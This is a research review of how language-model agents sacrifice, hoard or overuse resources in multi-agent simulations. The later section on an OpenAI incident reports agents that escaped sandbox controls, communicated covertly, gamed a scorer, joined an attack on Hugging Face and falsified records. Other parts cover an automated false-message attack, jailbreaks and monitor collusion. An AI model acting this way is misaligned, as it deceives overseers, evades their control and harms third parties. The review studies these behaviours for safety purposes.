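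Under fatal scarcity, the same models accepted their own removal 91% of the time with one note and 2.5% with another. Rehm concludes that there is "almost no stable disposition to discover". If so, it makes little sense to ask how self-sacrificing a model is without specifying its prompt.

However, the note on duty describes cooperation as a virtue, endorses removing members when the group's survival requires it, and says that communal survival will reward the sacrifice. Because this wording is so strong, Rehm treats the note's effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. The note on self-interest tells the agent to put its own survival above any collective claim. A model that follows instructions well would vote very differently under the two notes, whatever it would have done without them.

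The votes also depended on whether a sacrifice would help. With no note, models facing fatal scarcity agreed to leave in 34% of votes, compared with 8% under duress and only 4% when fish were abundant. Under abundance, where removing someone saves nobody, the rates with the duty note and the self-interest note differed by no more than nine points. The duty note evidently did not make the models agree to every sacrifice proposed.

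Among five models that Rehm could compare directly, longer reasoning also changed more votes on the voter's own removal from no to yes (155) than from yes to no (44). It raised overall approval under duress and fatal scarcity but slightly lowered it under abundance.

So the models may have a fairly consistent tendency to adopt the priorities in the prompt and then accept a loss if it serves those priorities. That would match the Energy Society, where the models started donating when the goal changed from their own energy to everyone's. The ballots in GovSim-SelfGovern included no goal unless a note supplied one. A better test would add a plain shared objective, such as maximising the number of agents active in the last round, without praising sacrifice or promising a reward.

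A model that bases its vote on the stakes can also be misled by false claims about them. Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to approve a removal when resources were abundant. The resulting message was framed as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake was failing and that the removed agent had consented and would receive support. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40.

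These ballots were single calls to a model outside any game, so nothing happened to a voter that approved its own removal. Each set of ballots also used only one law. The 91% comes from 80 ballots, but some models gave nearly identical answers whenever Rehm repeated a question, so fewer than 80 of the decisions were independent. The live games had consequences within the simulation, but there were only five runs for each model in each version.

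### Fifteen days in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied removal in a much less controlled setting. It placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools and access to live news. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it. Removal required votes from 70% of all agents, which meant seven votes in a group of ten.

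Agents had to spend credits to recharge. They earned credits by presenting their achievements for the others to vote on, and they could give credits away or steal them. They had no shared objective. Each had a role with its own aims, and the prompt gave each of them the ultimate goal to live, explore and thrive.

Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town that differed only in the language model. All ten agents survived in the towns running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and none survived in those running on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. Three survived in a town that mixed the four models. The researchers ran each version several times and found the same general pattern, but they report figures from one representative run of each, so the results do not establish a ranking of the models.

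Survival had little to do with good behaviour. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, by Emergence AI, the company behind the study, agents in the Gemini town committed 683 crimes and those in the Claude town committed none. Agents in the Grok town committed 183 crimes before they all died in about four days.

The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and all died within a week. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that they forgot to prioritise their own survival. Nothing suggests that they gave up energy to help anyone, so this was neglect rather than sacrifice. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) says they discussed plans for cooperation until they all starved, but Akkil and colleagues found that they neither coordinated nor voted.

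Survival is not good evidence of mutual aid either. Agents in the Claude town gave one another an average of 0.81 credits per agent per day, compared with 4.44 in the mixed town, where most agents died. Akkil and colleagues also used credit records to confirm 18 false pleas for help in the Claude town, in which an agent claimed to be out of credits and about to shut down while it still had some. A plea sent to several agents counted several times. An agent that gave away its last credit in response could have made a real sacrifice for a teammate that did not need it.

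### The agent that voted for its own removal

The study attracted attention partly because of reports that agents had chosen to destroy themselves, such as Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. The documented case involves one agent, Mira, and appears in the company's account. Akkil and colleagues' paper does not mention the case, but it confirms that a vote could remove an agent.

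Emergence AI says that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and Mira's relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Huxiu reports that this happened in the mixed town, after Mira and another agent, Flora, had taken power together, burned down public buildings and then split. That location fits the paper's figures, which show that the Gemini and Claude towns lost no agents.

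Mira could not have deleted itself alone, since a deciding vote implies that other agents had already supported the removal. They had an obvious reason to support it, because Mira and Flora, both running on Gemini 3 Flash, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents in the mixed town.

Removing Mira might therefore have benefited the others, but in its diary Mira gave preserving coherence as its reason and did not mention helping the town. Without some sign that Mira expected the group to gain, its vote does not meet this report's definition of self-sacrifice, even though it gave up its continued operation. The votes in the Sonnet 4.5 fishing group are a better example, because those agents supported a law meant to keep the group's food supply from collapsing.

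## Do groups of agents hoard, or do they overuse?

In most of the studies in this section, each agent had an individual objective or no explicit goal, so the results are only indirect evidence about groups that share one. They show what language models tend to do with a surplus or a common supply when they haven't been told to put the group first. The evidence is stronger for overuse than for hoarding. Models drained a shared reserve that they could have maintained, whereas the agents that appeared to hoard often had little to spend their stock on, or died without using it.

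### A windfall that agents kept

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food and can pay one another, and the simulation accounts for every rupee. Some of them own businesses and set prices and wages.

In nine of the 91 runs analysed, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees about a day after the start. The grant was roughly a fifth of the median agent's wealth. About 13 simulated days later, they still had 96.7% of it. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees on purchases since the grant, compared with 1,896 for the other 80 agents. The difference is 4% of the grant, and a separate estimate based on the agents' wealth gives 3.3%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20% to 50%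 of a windfall.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the periods differ. The human range comes partly from a study of the 2001 American tax rebates, which measured spending over three months. At the same rate, the agents would have spent 23% to 28% of the grant in three months, which is within the human range. This is a rough projection from an effect that may be zero, but Regmi and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from short runs. In their ordinary runs, the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth ranks was 0.96 after two weeks and 0.75 after 26 weeks, although only one run lasted that long.

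The agents also had plenty of money before the grant. Those that did not receive it spent about 146 rupees a day on purchases. At that rate, the median agent's wealth in an ordinary run would have lasted more than five months.

A stock that large looks excessive for a buffer, but keeping it is hoarding only if someone else could use the money. The published design doesn't reward agents for spending or give them neighbours in urgent need. A family might spend a windfall on an overdue bill or a holiday, but these agents apparently had no such wants, so they may have kept the money simply because they had no reason to do anything else with it.

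Caution could produce the same result, and an experiment could tell the two explanations apart. Cautious agents should spend more if their wages become guaranteed. Agents with no reason to spend should ignore the guarantee but spend more if they face a new need, such as a medical bill.

The business owners' behaviour fits the idea that agents rarely used the options they had. Runs with twelve times as many tourist arrivals had 4.6 times as much business revenue, but wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of menu prices. In a typical run, the 100 agents took around 28,000 actions, about 18 of which set a price. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might change their behaviour, but they did not test this.

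All nine grant runs used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. In ordinary runs, replacing it with gpt-oss-20b lowered the median agent's wealth by 23%, so another model might have treated the grant differently. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, who all work for the company Karela Technologies, have released their data and analysis code but not the simulation platform, so outsiders can check the calculations but cannot rerun the simulation.

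### Food left uneaten

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Survival Games* that DeepSeek's models frequently hoarded resources, while OpenAI's showed restraint.

In the simulation, a robot and two simulated humans have 15 units of food each and no way to get more. Each needs to eat three units a day to stay healthy. The model being tested controls the robot, which belongs to one of the humans. The prompt tells the robot to help its owner, but also that avoiding death is always its top priority. Each model had three runs.

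| Model controlling the robot | Days survived | Food left at death | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues counted violations such as deception, stealing and spying, but not hoarding. Their figures for leftover food do not support a difference between the companies either. Every robot starved with more than half its food uneaten, although 15 units could have kept it fully fed for five days. DeepSeek-R1 had the most violations, nearly all of them spying, but left the least food.

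A robot that starves with 12 units of food in store has failed to eat rather than kept a useful reserve. The humans also died with food left, between 4 and 11 units on average, so they did not die for lack of the food the robot was holding.

The difference between the companies also disappeared in a version that automatically fed any agent about to starve. None of the four models committed a violation until the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Each model then committed more than 180 violations, and GPT-4o committed the most, 244.

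In another test, the robot started with no food, its owner with 10 units and the other human with 100. Chen and colleagues examined only the robot's plan for the first day, and repeated the test ten times. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 of stealing, and o4-mini's contained two. A prompt about ethics eliminated all the violations. The planned thefts are poor evidence of hoarding because the robot was in need and a human had the surplus.

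### When a surplus protects its owner

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, count surplus resources as a sign of power-seeking. In their main experiments, 25 GPT-4o agents live in a community with three factories. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day to survive and starts with seven to nine. It earns more by working at a factory, and it can also give resources away, attack another agent or propose merging two factories.

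The agents had no shared objective. Zhang and colleagues varied the values in the agents' prompts, for example by telling them to value or reject power over people and resources. They ran the simulation 312 times, including exploratory runs.

GPT-5 then searched the logs for seven kinds of behaviour. Its instructions defined power-seeking as action aimed mainly at gaining control, influence or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. The researchers checked 30 of the labelled excerpts by hand and found no errors. Telling agents to value power increased mainly power-seeking and betrayal. This is close to what the agents were told to do, so it does not show that the models hoard unprompted.

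The definition also takes in some sensible buffers, because a stock against a shortage three weeks away exceeds what an agent needs in the short term. In this community, agents have a further reason to keep a surplus. If an attacker holds *a* units and its target holds *b*, the attack succeeds with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))).

A successful attack removes the target and gives the attacker everything it had, while a failed one has no effect. If two agents have 8 units each, an attack by either on the other has an even chance of success. If one gives the other 2 units, they hold 6 and 10, and the recipient has a 98% chance of success if it attacks the donor. An agent with 4 units more than its attacker has less than a 2% chance of losing.

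Holding more than it needs to eat is therefore a reasonable precaution for an individual agent. But safety depends only on the difference between agents' stocks, so if every agent adds 4 units, none is safer. A group with a shared objective would have little reason to attack its own members and could put the stored units to better use. Agents in this simulation may therefore build large stocks more to protect themselves from other agents than because they prefer to accumulate.

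Groups of agents can apparently save too little as well as too much. Communities did worse as more agents valued power, but when all of them were told to reject it, they gave resources away to keep everyone equal and invested too little in growth, and the population continued to decline.

Agents shared energy in every version of *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which they look for food and leave written records for one another. Altruistic acts often outnumbered purely individualistic ones. Agents were more aggressive and territorial when food was abundant than in the other versions.

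### Draining a shared reserve

The clearest evidence of overuse comes from a simulation of a shared energy reserve by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. They tested groups of four copies of the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each model had ten runs in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in total. Each run lasted 24 rounds. The agents did not know how long a run would last and could not communicate.

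Each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can choose to switch off. It can keep its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to the reserve. At night, the agent draws on its battery first and can then request the rest from the reserve. Anything it still needs has to come from the expensive public grid. The instructions in each agent's prompt are to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasts and to keep useful charge in its own battery.

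If the agents keep all their surplus, each is still 2.75 kWh short, which makes the group 11 kWh short. The demand-to-yield ratio is the group's shortage divided by the most energy the reserve can regenerate in one round. If the reserve can regenerate 13.75 kWh, the ratio is 0.8 and there is enough for everyone. If it can regenerate only 9.17 kWh, the ratio is 1.2 and meeting every need slowly empties the reserve.

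The reserve gap measures how far the reserve falls below the level at which it refills fastest. At first this level is 30 kWh, half of the reserve's capacity. A round that ends with 30 kWh or more scores 0, one that ends with 15 kWh scores 0.5, and one that ends empty scores 1. The reserve gap is the average of these scores over all 24 rounds.

| Model | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, more reasoning |
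|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

The models maintained the reserve almost perfectly while it could meet their needs, but overused it once it could not. At a ratio of 1.2 with ordinary reasoning, 29 of the 30 runs ended a night with the reserve practically empty. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal, but not the other two.

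The planner calculation showed that the overuse was avoidable, and the saving required was small. At a ratio of 1.2, the group needed 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could regenerate. Each agent could have covered its share by cutting about 0.5 kWh of the 3 kWh it could do without.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report how much surplus the agents kept or contributed, but their other results allow an estimate. Suppose every agent keeps all its surplus, contributes nothing and switches nothing off. Because the batteries start with some charge, the group requests only 1 kWh in the first round and 11 kWh in each later round. Its requests over the first 12 rounds average 1.11 times the reserve's peak regeneration. Under the published rules, the reserve runs out around round 14 and the reserve gap is about 0.58.

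Grok's groups requested 1.11 times the peak, emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average, and had a reserve gap of 0.576. Therefore, their agents probably kept nearly all their surplus and switched off almost nothing while the reserve lasted.

Gemini's agents requested more, 1.48 times the peak. Agents could request only what their batteries did not cover, so Gemini's must have stored less. They probably contributed at least 3.4 kWh of the group's 29 kWh daily surplus and then requested it back, unless they left it unused. GPT's agents requested 1.04 times the peak, which suggests they switched off a little of their demand.

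Such generosity would not have saved the reserve. An agent that contributes 1 kWh has 1 kWh less for the night, and if it requests that energy back, the reserve ends up slightly lower because 5% of each contribution is lost. The reserve benefits only if the agents draw less from it overall.

The experiment shows overuse, but the agents could hardly have built up private hoards. A battery holds 10 kWh, and an agent needs at least 7 kWh each night even with everything optional switched off. An agent draws this energy from its battery first, so the battery can never carry more than 3 kWh into the next day.

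Grok's agents seem to have cut back once the reserve was empty. If they had left everything running, they would have needed about 110 kWh from the grid by the end of the run. They took only 28 kWh, so they must have switched off most of their optional demand. If the group had switched off around 2 kWh per round from the start, it would have gone without at most 50 kWh in total and kept the reserve intact.

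Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cannot tell whether the models overused the reserve because they planned badly, misunderstood how it refilled or expected the others to take what they left. They also never gave the models the planner's goal of serving the whole group, so their results don't show whether a shared objective would have prevented the overuse.

### The same act seen from two sides

The town's agents accumulated money without draining a common supply, while the energy users drained one and accumulated little. When agents can move units from a common pool into private accounts and leave them there, they do both at once. The same behavior will look like hoarding or overuse depending on whether someone checks the accounts or the pool.

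*The agents, they just want to talk*, a blog post by snats, describes an informal test from September 2026. Five agents running on GPT-5.6 were each told to live as long as possible. In one session, each had a budget of 2,000 output tokens, and a common pool held another 2,000. Agents raced to transfer the pool into their own budgets. They then found that they could take tokens from one another, and one agent took 1,750 from a teammate while agents were promising in a shared file to cooperate.

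This was a personal project with a few transcripts, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how much the goal matters. An agent told to live as long as possible can always use more tokens, so taking the whole pool is a sensible way to follow the instruction. But that transfer leaves four agents in the group with nothing to draw on when they run low.

Withdrawing units from a shared pool can harm a group even if nobody uses them. Suppose a pool of 100 units grows by 10% a round, while units in private accounts do not grow. If five agents withdraw 10 units each and keep them, the group still has 100 units, but the pool will add only 5 in the next round instead of 10.

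The wording of a shared objective could also encourage agents to empty a pool. If the Energy Society had a common pool, energy in it would not count towards the agents' total, so they could raise that total by moving all of it into their own accounts before the last round. A goal that also counted the pool would remove this incentive.

### Does a shared objective reduce stockpiling?

No published experiment appears to have both varied whether agents share an objective and measured stockpiling directly. The Energy Society comes closest. Hansen and colleagues changed the goal and recorded each agent's energy at the start of every round, but they did not measure how much energy an agent held beyond its likely needs while a teammate was short.

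Their results hint at an answer. With the individual objective, the three small models' stocks grew while the two large models ran out and received nothing. Gemma's stock grew by roughly 1,500 units over 30 rounds, enough for nearly 12 more rounds at its usual rate of use. With the shared objective, the small models' stocks generally shrank.

The shared objective therefore seems to have reduced stockpiling, but that was not necessarily an improvement, because most gifts went to the two least efficient agents. A cleaner test of hoarding would use a shared goal for which leftover energy has no value, such as finishing a fixed set of tasks.

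## What have working agents done, and was it concern for one another?

In July 2026, some AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI gave up their own chances of passing so that other agents could learn from the result. The evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out before i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reported the behaviour on 18 November. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

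The agents had no shared objective. Each had to break into its own target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other route. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, although the test's designers had not intended this.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. About 90% of these ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents got past the controls around their test environment, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

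OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* makes clear that the company had not authorised this communication. Similar communication had happened before. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) traces the breach to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, whoever discovered it. That made it a public good, so an agent interested only in its own score had a reason to leave the work to others. METR noticed no such free-riding. Most agents shared what they found, often with no clear benefit to their own task.

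### Experiments that could end an agent's run

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it normally learned nothing about how the scorer worked. One agent, known on the board as 49903, proposed leaving behind a script that would post a message when the scorer checked the answer. The script might disrupt the check and make the agent fail, and only the other agents would see the message. METR calls such acts "self-risking experiments". Many of these scripts failed, but one revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer, which later agents used to improve their own scripts.

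Another agent volunteered to try forcing a restart of its own working environment, after a teammate warned that the agent might lose its small remaining budget. It promised to report back but never did. Its transcript ends just after the attempt, and the other agents soon told everyone not to try the same thing.

A coordinating agent assigned recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. One recruit promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the recruit had no score left to lose and that the information would save "hundreds". The recruit noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". METR could not confirm that the recruit went ahead, or determine what happened to an agent with a very large budget that gave in to similar pressure.

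Some agents refused to take the risk. When agent 49903 was about to submit its own answer, it estimated that its experiment might have more than a 20% chance of making it fail. It decided the likely benefit was too small and deleted the script.

Several of the volunteers believed they had already failed. They had seen the answer to their task after other agents worked it out by a forbidden method, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. An agent that thinks its score is already lost expects to lose little by giving up its run, so these cases only weakly meet the definition of self-sacrifice.

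However, the agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had. The recruiter's message apparently asked the reluctant recruit to submit a deliberately wrong answer, which would have turned a pass into a fail, a larger loss than the agents expected. Many of the sacrifices also look wasted, because the group was trying to get around a check that did not exist and never found a general way to do so during the period studied.

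METR does not give a total number of sacrifices. The nearest figure comes from 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour for new participants. An AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective, with some agents having more than one reason. These are reasons for joining an attack, so the figure of 21 does not measure how often agents sacrificed themselves.

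The times at which runs ended are a further hint that risky experiments stopped some agents. During one round of these experiments, seven agents stopped running within five minutes. No other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. METR did not have a chance to confirm that the experiments were the cause.

The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and select examples, and they had no time to check many of its classifications. It was one of the two models involved in the incident, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The quoted reasoning is therefore more reliable than their account of how common or well organised the behaviour was.

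### What the group stored

Most of what the agents saved for later use was information. METR identified at least 5,855 files on the message board, including tools and compressed archives. Some agents backed up their notes there in case a restart erased them. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then took over the research.

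This is closer to sharing than to hoarding. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 had an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials beyond any immediate use. When the group kept a stolen password, the other agents lost nothing, but the account's owner was exposed to harm.

At least one agent considered finishing with a method before sharing it, in case a rush of other agents led someone to fix the flaw it relied on. That is a reason to delay sharing rather than to hoard. The investigation did not measure whether agents held back anything that others needed, so it cannot show how common hoarding was.

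### Five models and seven ways to help

METR concludes that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Cassel and colleagues tested for something similar under more controlled conditions. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions may benefit or harm others that might have a welfare, for their own sake and regardless of their usefulness. This includes sparing another agent a bad experience and satisfying its preferences. They could not establish what caused behaviour that fits this definition, so they measured only the behaviour itself, which they call apparent welfare regard.

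They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings.

| Setting | What the agent could do for another model | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comfort a subagent after hostile code reviews, or report the reviewer | Very little |
| Peer | Comfort or help an agent stuck on a proof | A little time, or more if it helped |
| Coworker, computing queue | Pause or cancel its own jobs | Progress on its task |
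| Coworker, software testing | Share testing capacity | Progress on its task |
| Coworker, procurement | Share resources | Resources for its task |
| Monitor | Intervene when one agent is hostile to another | Time for other reviews |
| Researcher | Object to, soften or refuse an experiment on a model | Part of what the user requested |

Averaged across the settings, Claude appeared to show regard for other agents' welfare 38% of the time, and the other models did so 27% to 32% of the time. These averages are not rates of self-sacrifice, because they count kind words as well as actions in which an agent gave something up. Grok almost never comforted another agent, but it was the most willing to give up its own jobs in the computing queue. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, and GPT did the opposite.

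In the researcher setting, Claude gave subjects facing impossible tasks a way to leave the experiment 29% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini. The user had not asked for this. Across the models, the rate of protective measures was 3% when the experiment measured cheating under pressure and 43% when the user was only curious to watch an agent spiral.

Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated its own worse. Claude's rate was 48% towards Claude models and 36% towards the rest. In the procurement setting, Cassel and colleagues separated the other agent's name from the model actually running, and found that only the name had a clear effect. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 51% of the time when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but to Opus 4.8 only 15% of the time when it was labelled GPT-5.5.

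Claude rarely mentioned this preference. It usually said it was maximising efficiency when it gave resources to a supposed Claude model, and that it had to focus on its own task when it refused another model. It rated the two models as about equally capable, so a belief that Opus would use the resources better does not explain the difference.

The researchers studied three other influences on Claude:

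- **Size:** Claude planned experiments on 66 openly available models. It voiced more concern about larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between concern and size. The models' scores on a general knowledge test added nothing to the prediction.
- **Distress:** Claude could continue its own task or abandon it to help a peer. It stayed on its task when the peer's message expressed no distress to moderate distress, but was extremely likely to help when the distress was high or extreme.
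- **Cost:** As a monitor, Claude always intervened in a hostile conversation when this left fewer than three others unreviewed. It intervened less often as the number rose towards 200. This result covers only the three of six conversations in which cost made a difference.

The distress test is the closest to the July incident because Claude had to give up its own task. But it was a single exchange with a scripted peer, and the result had no later consequences for Claude. In the software-testing setting, sharing also depended heavily on Claude's job description. Claude almost always shared when its role was to look after all the agents' results, and almost never when its role was to advance its own service.

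### Five explanations for a costly act

An agent that gives up its run may be pursuing a goal, acting out of regard for another agent, obeying a request, imitating human stories or repeating something that training rewarded. The last explanation is about where the behaviour came from, so it can be true alongside any of the others. For example, an agent may obey a request because training rewarded obedience.

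Pursuit of a goal may explain the July agents' behavior even though they had individual tasks. King (2026), in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, argues that a selfish agent could benefit from a policy of sacrifice. Suppose ten agents each have a 50% chance of passing, but if one gave up its run, the other nine would each have a 70% chance. If that agent is picked at random, each of the ten has a 63% chance of passing before the choice is made (0.9 × 70%), so all ten should agree to the plan.

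But the chosen agent would then do better to back out, since that gives it a 50% chance of passing and going through with the sacrifice gives it none. King suggested that reinforcement learning would produce agents that kept to such plans anyway. A reader objected that many common training methods favour whatever is best for the agent at the moment of choice, and King now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious". Another reader gave a simpler explanation: the volunteers thought they would fail either way.

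The need to fool the scorer cannot explain every case of help. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (dactyl, 2026) cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some agents had solved their tasks legitimately and still went on to help the others. These agents may have given up nothing by helping after they had succeeded, so their help is better evidence of cooperation than of self-sacrifice.

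dactyl suspects that the agents learned this behaviour from group rewards in training, under which an agent with a poor chance of success can score higher by helping the others than by working alone. It may keep this habit in a test with separate scores, where it no longer pays.

In its report, quoted by dactyl, OpenAI says that it trains agents to work together, and that rare cases of agents collaborating through side channels probably began as a generalisation from that training. It is still a guess that the training rewarded agents for the group's total result, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Anthropic found that current models still struggle to treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers, which suggests that more capable models do not automatically cooperate this smoothly.

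The sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University, quoted by i24NEWS, also lists group rewards as a possible cause and offers two other hypotheses. Models trained to be agreeable may give in when other agents press them, and models trained on human writing may reproduce its many examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice.

An experimenter could separate the explanations with the following tests. The last column shows which explanation predicts a sacrifice.

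| Explanations | Test | Sacrifice expected from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or regard | Helping another agent would worsen the result the agent is pursuing | Regard |
| Goal or obedience | A teammate requests a sacrifice that clearly would not help | Obedience |
| Goal or imitation | The stakes are too small to justify a sacrifice, but the prompt describes a heroic rescue | Imitation |
| Goal or rewards | A sacrifice that paid off in training no longer serves the stated goal | Rewards |
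| Regard or obedience | An agent badly needs help but nobody asks for any | Regard |
| Regard or imitation | One agent has a serious need and describes it flatly; another has a trivial need and describes it dramatically | Regard, for the first; imitation, for the second |
| Regard or rewards | Another agent could be spared distress, but no agent's score would improve | Regard |
| Obedience or imitation | A teammate makes a bare request, with no story or emotion | Obedience |
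| Obedience or rewards | An agent could raise its teammates' scores, but nobody has asked it to | Rewards |
| Imitation or rewards | The same model takes the test before and after training with group rewards | Imitation, before and after; rewards, only after |

No existing study ran the whole set, but some results are relevant. A reader of dactyl's post notes that the July incident contains evidence for both calculation and obedience. The first agents to leave scripts for the scorer acted on their own initiative, and agent 49903 weighed the risk and backed out. Later volunteers mostly acted after a recruiter or coordinator told them to. The same reader suggests that an agent trained as part of a larger system might learn to follow whatever instructions it finds, without any sense of the group's goal.

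In the study by Cassel and colleagues, the effect of the job description could be explained by obedience to an operator. Agents were less obedient to each other. When some refused to give up their places in the computing queue, some waiting agents sent them fake system messages telling them to cancel their jobs, but the recipients generally recognised the trick. Claude's response to a peer's distress could be explained by either concern or imitation, since only the peer's words changed. Claude also gave more to an agent labelled Claude, which could reflect trust or a tendency to treat other copies as part of itself.

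Earlier results are similarly mixed. In the Energy Society, donations began when the goal changed, which is consistent with agents pursuing a goal, but most went to the agents least able to use them. In the fishing simulation, a short note about duty or self-interest changed most of the votes agents cast on their own removal, which is consistent with obedience. Different explanations probably hold for different models and situations, so a single test should not decide the question for all of them.

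### Why it matters for safety

Operators can discourage an agent from breaking rules by giving it a failing grade when they catch it. This works less well if the agent values only the group's result. Suppose 100 agents each have a 60% chance of passing a test, and one of them could run a forbidden experiment that would raise the others' chances by 2 percentage points. The operator detects half of these experiments and fails the agent responsible.

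Running the experiment would lower the agent's own chance of passing by 30 percentage points and gain it nothing, so an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to run it. An agent that cares about the group's total would run it, because the other 99 agents would gain 1.98 expected passes between them, against a loss of 0.3. Even if detection were certain, the loss would rise only to 0.6. The recruiters in July used the same logic when they looked for agents with little left to lose.

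Checking agents individually can also miss a plan divided among many of them. In July, one agent might search for login details while others tested them or passed on instructions, and each transcript recorded only part of what happened. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. METR worked out which agents were directing others by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them.

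METR's first set of about 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records only after receiving a nearly complete set. They found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small test. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part in it. Across all the transcripts, a few agents thought about alerting a human, but none tried to.

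AI developers often use one model to monitor another, which fails if the two collude. Concern for other models could make collusion more likely, especially within a model family. An agent that considers shutdown or surveillance harmful might also try to protect another agent from them. Cassel and colleagues cite a study in which all eight tested models acted to protect a peer from shutdown, but they note that nobody has yet shown that concern for another model's welfare leads to collusion. None of the models in their own study secretly sabotaged an experiment to protect its subject.

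### When the same behaviour is useful

Much of what the July agents did for one another would be good teamwork in an authorised project. They shared tools, passed on their notes before their runs ended and warned others about methods that had failed. An operator would often want an agent with little budget left to run a risky test if it could save hundreds of others from the same mistake. The harm came from the attack on other people's systems and the attempt to cheat, not from the agents' willingness to lose a score.

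Cooperation can also restrain agents. During the incident, one agent considered emailing a researcher from an account it had no right to use, but asked the board first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Cassel and colleagues point out that a lack of cooperation has its own dangers, such as escalating conflicts or problems that every agent leaves to the others.

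Even a harmless sacrifice can be unfair to the person the agent works for. Suppose two customers have each paid for an agent, and one agent gives up its computing time because the other has a more urgent deadline. The combined result may improve, but the customer whose agent gave up the time never agreed to lose it. This conflict doesn't arise if both agents belong to a company that wants them to share.

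## How can sacrifice and hoarding be measured in a simulation?

Nobody could count the sacrifices in the July incident, partly because a transcript does not show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In a simulation, a researcher can measure both sacrifice and hoarding by saving the state before a decision, replaying from that point with a different action and comparing the results.

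### A score for sacrifice

An agent's loss is its expected outcome from the action that was best for itself, minus its expected outcome from the action it took. The group's gain is the group's expected outcome from the action the agent took, minus the group's expected outcome from the action that was best for the agent. Both are measured in the objective's unit, such as energy or correct answers.

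Suppose a donor has 400 units of energy with two rounds left, and its partner has run out. Answering a question uses 120 units and gives the donor a 75% chance of earning 200, so each attempt adds 30 units on average. The donor does best for itself by answering a question in both rounds. It then finishes with 460 units on average, and its partner finishes with none.

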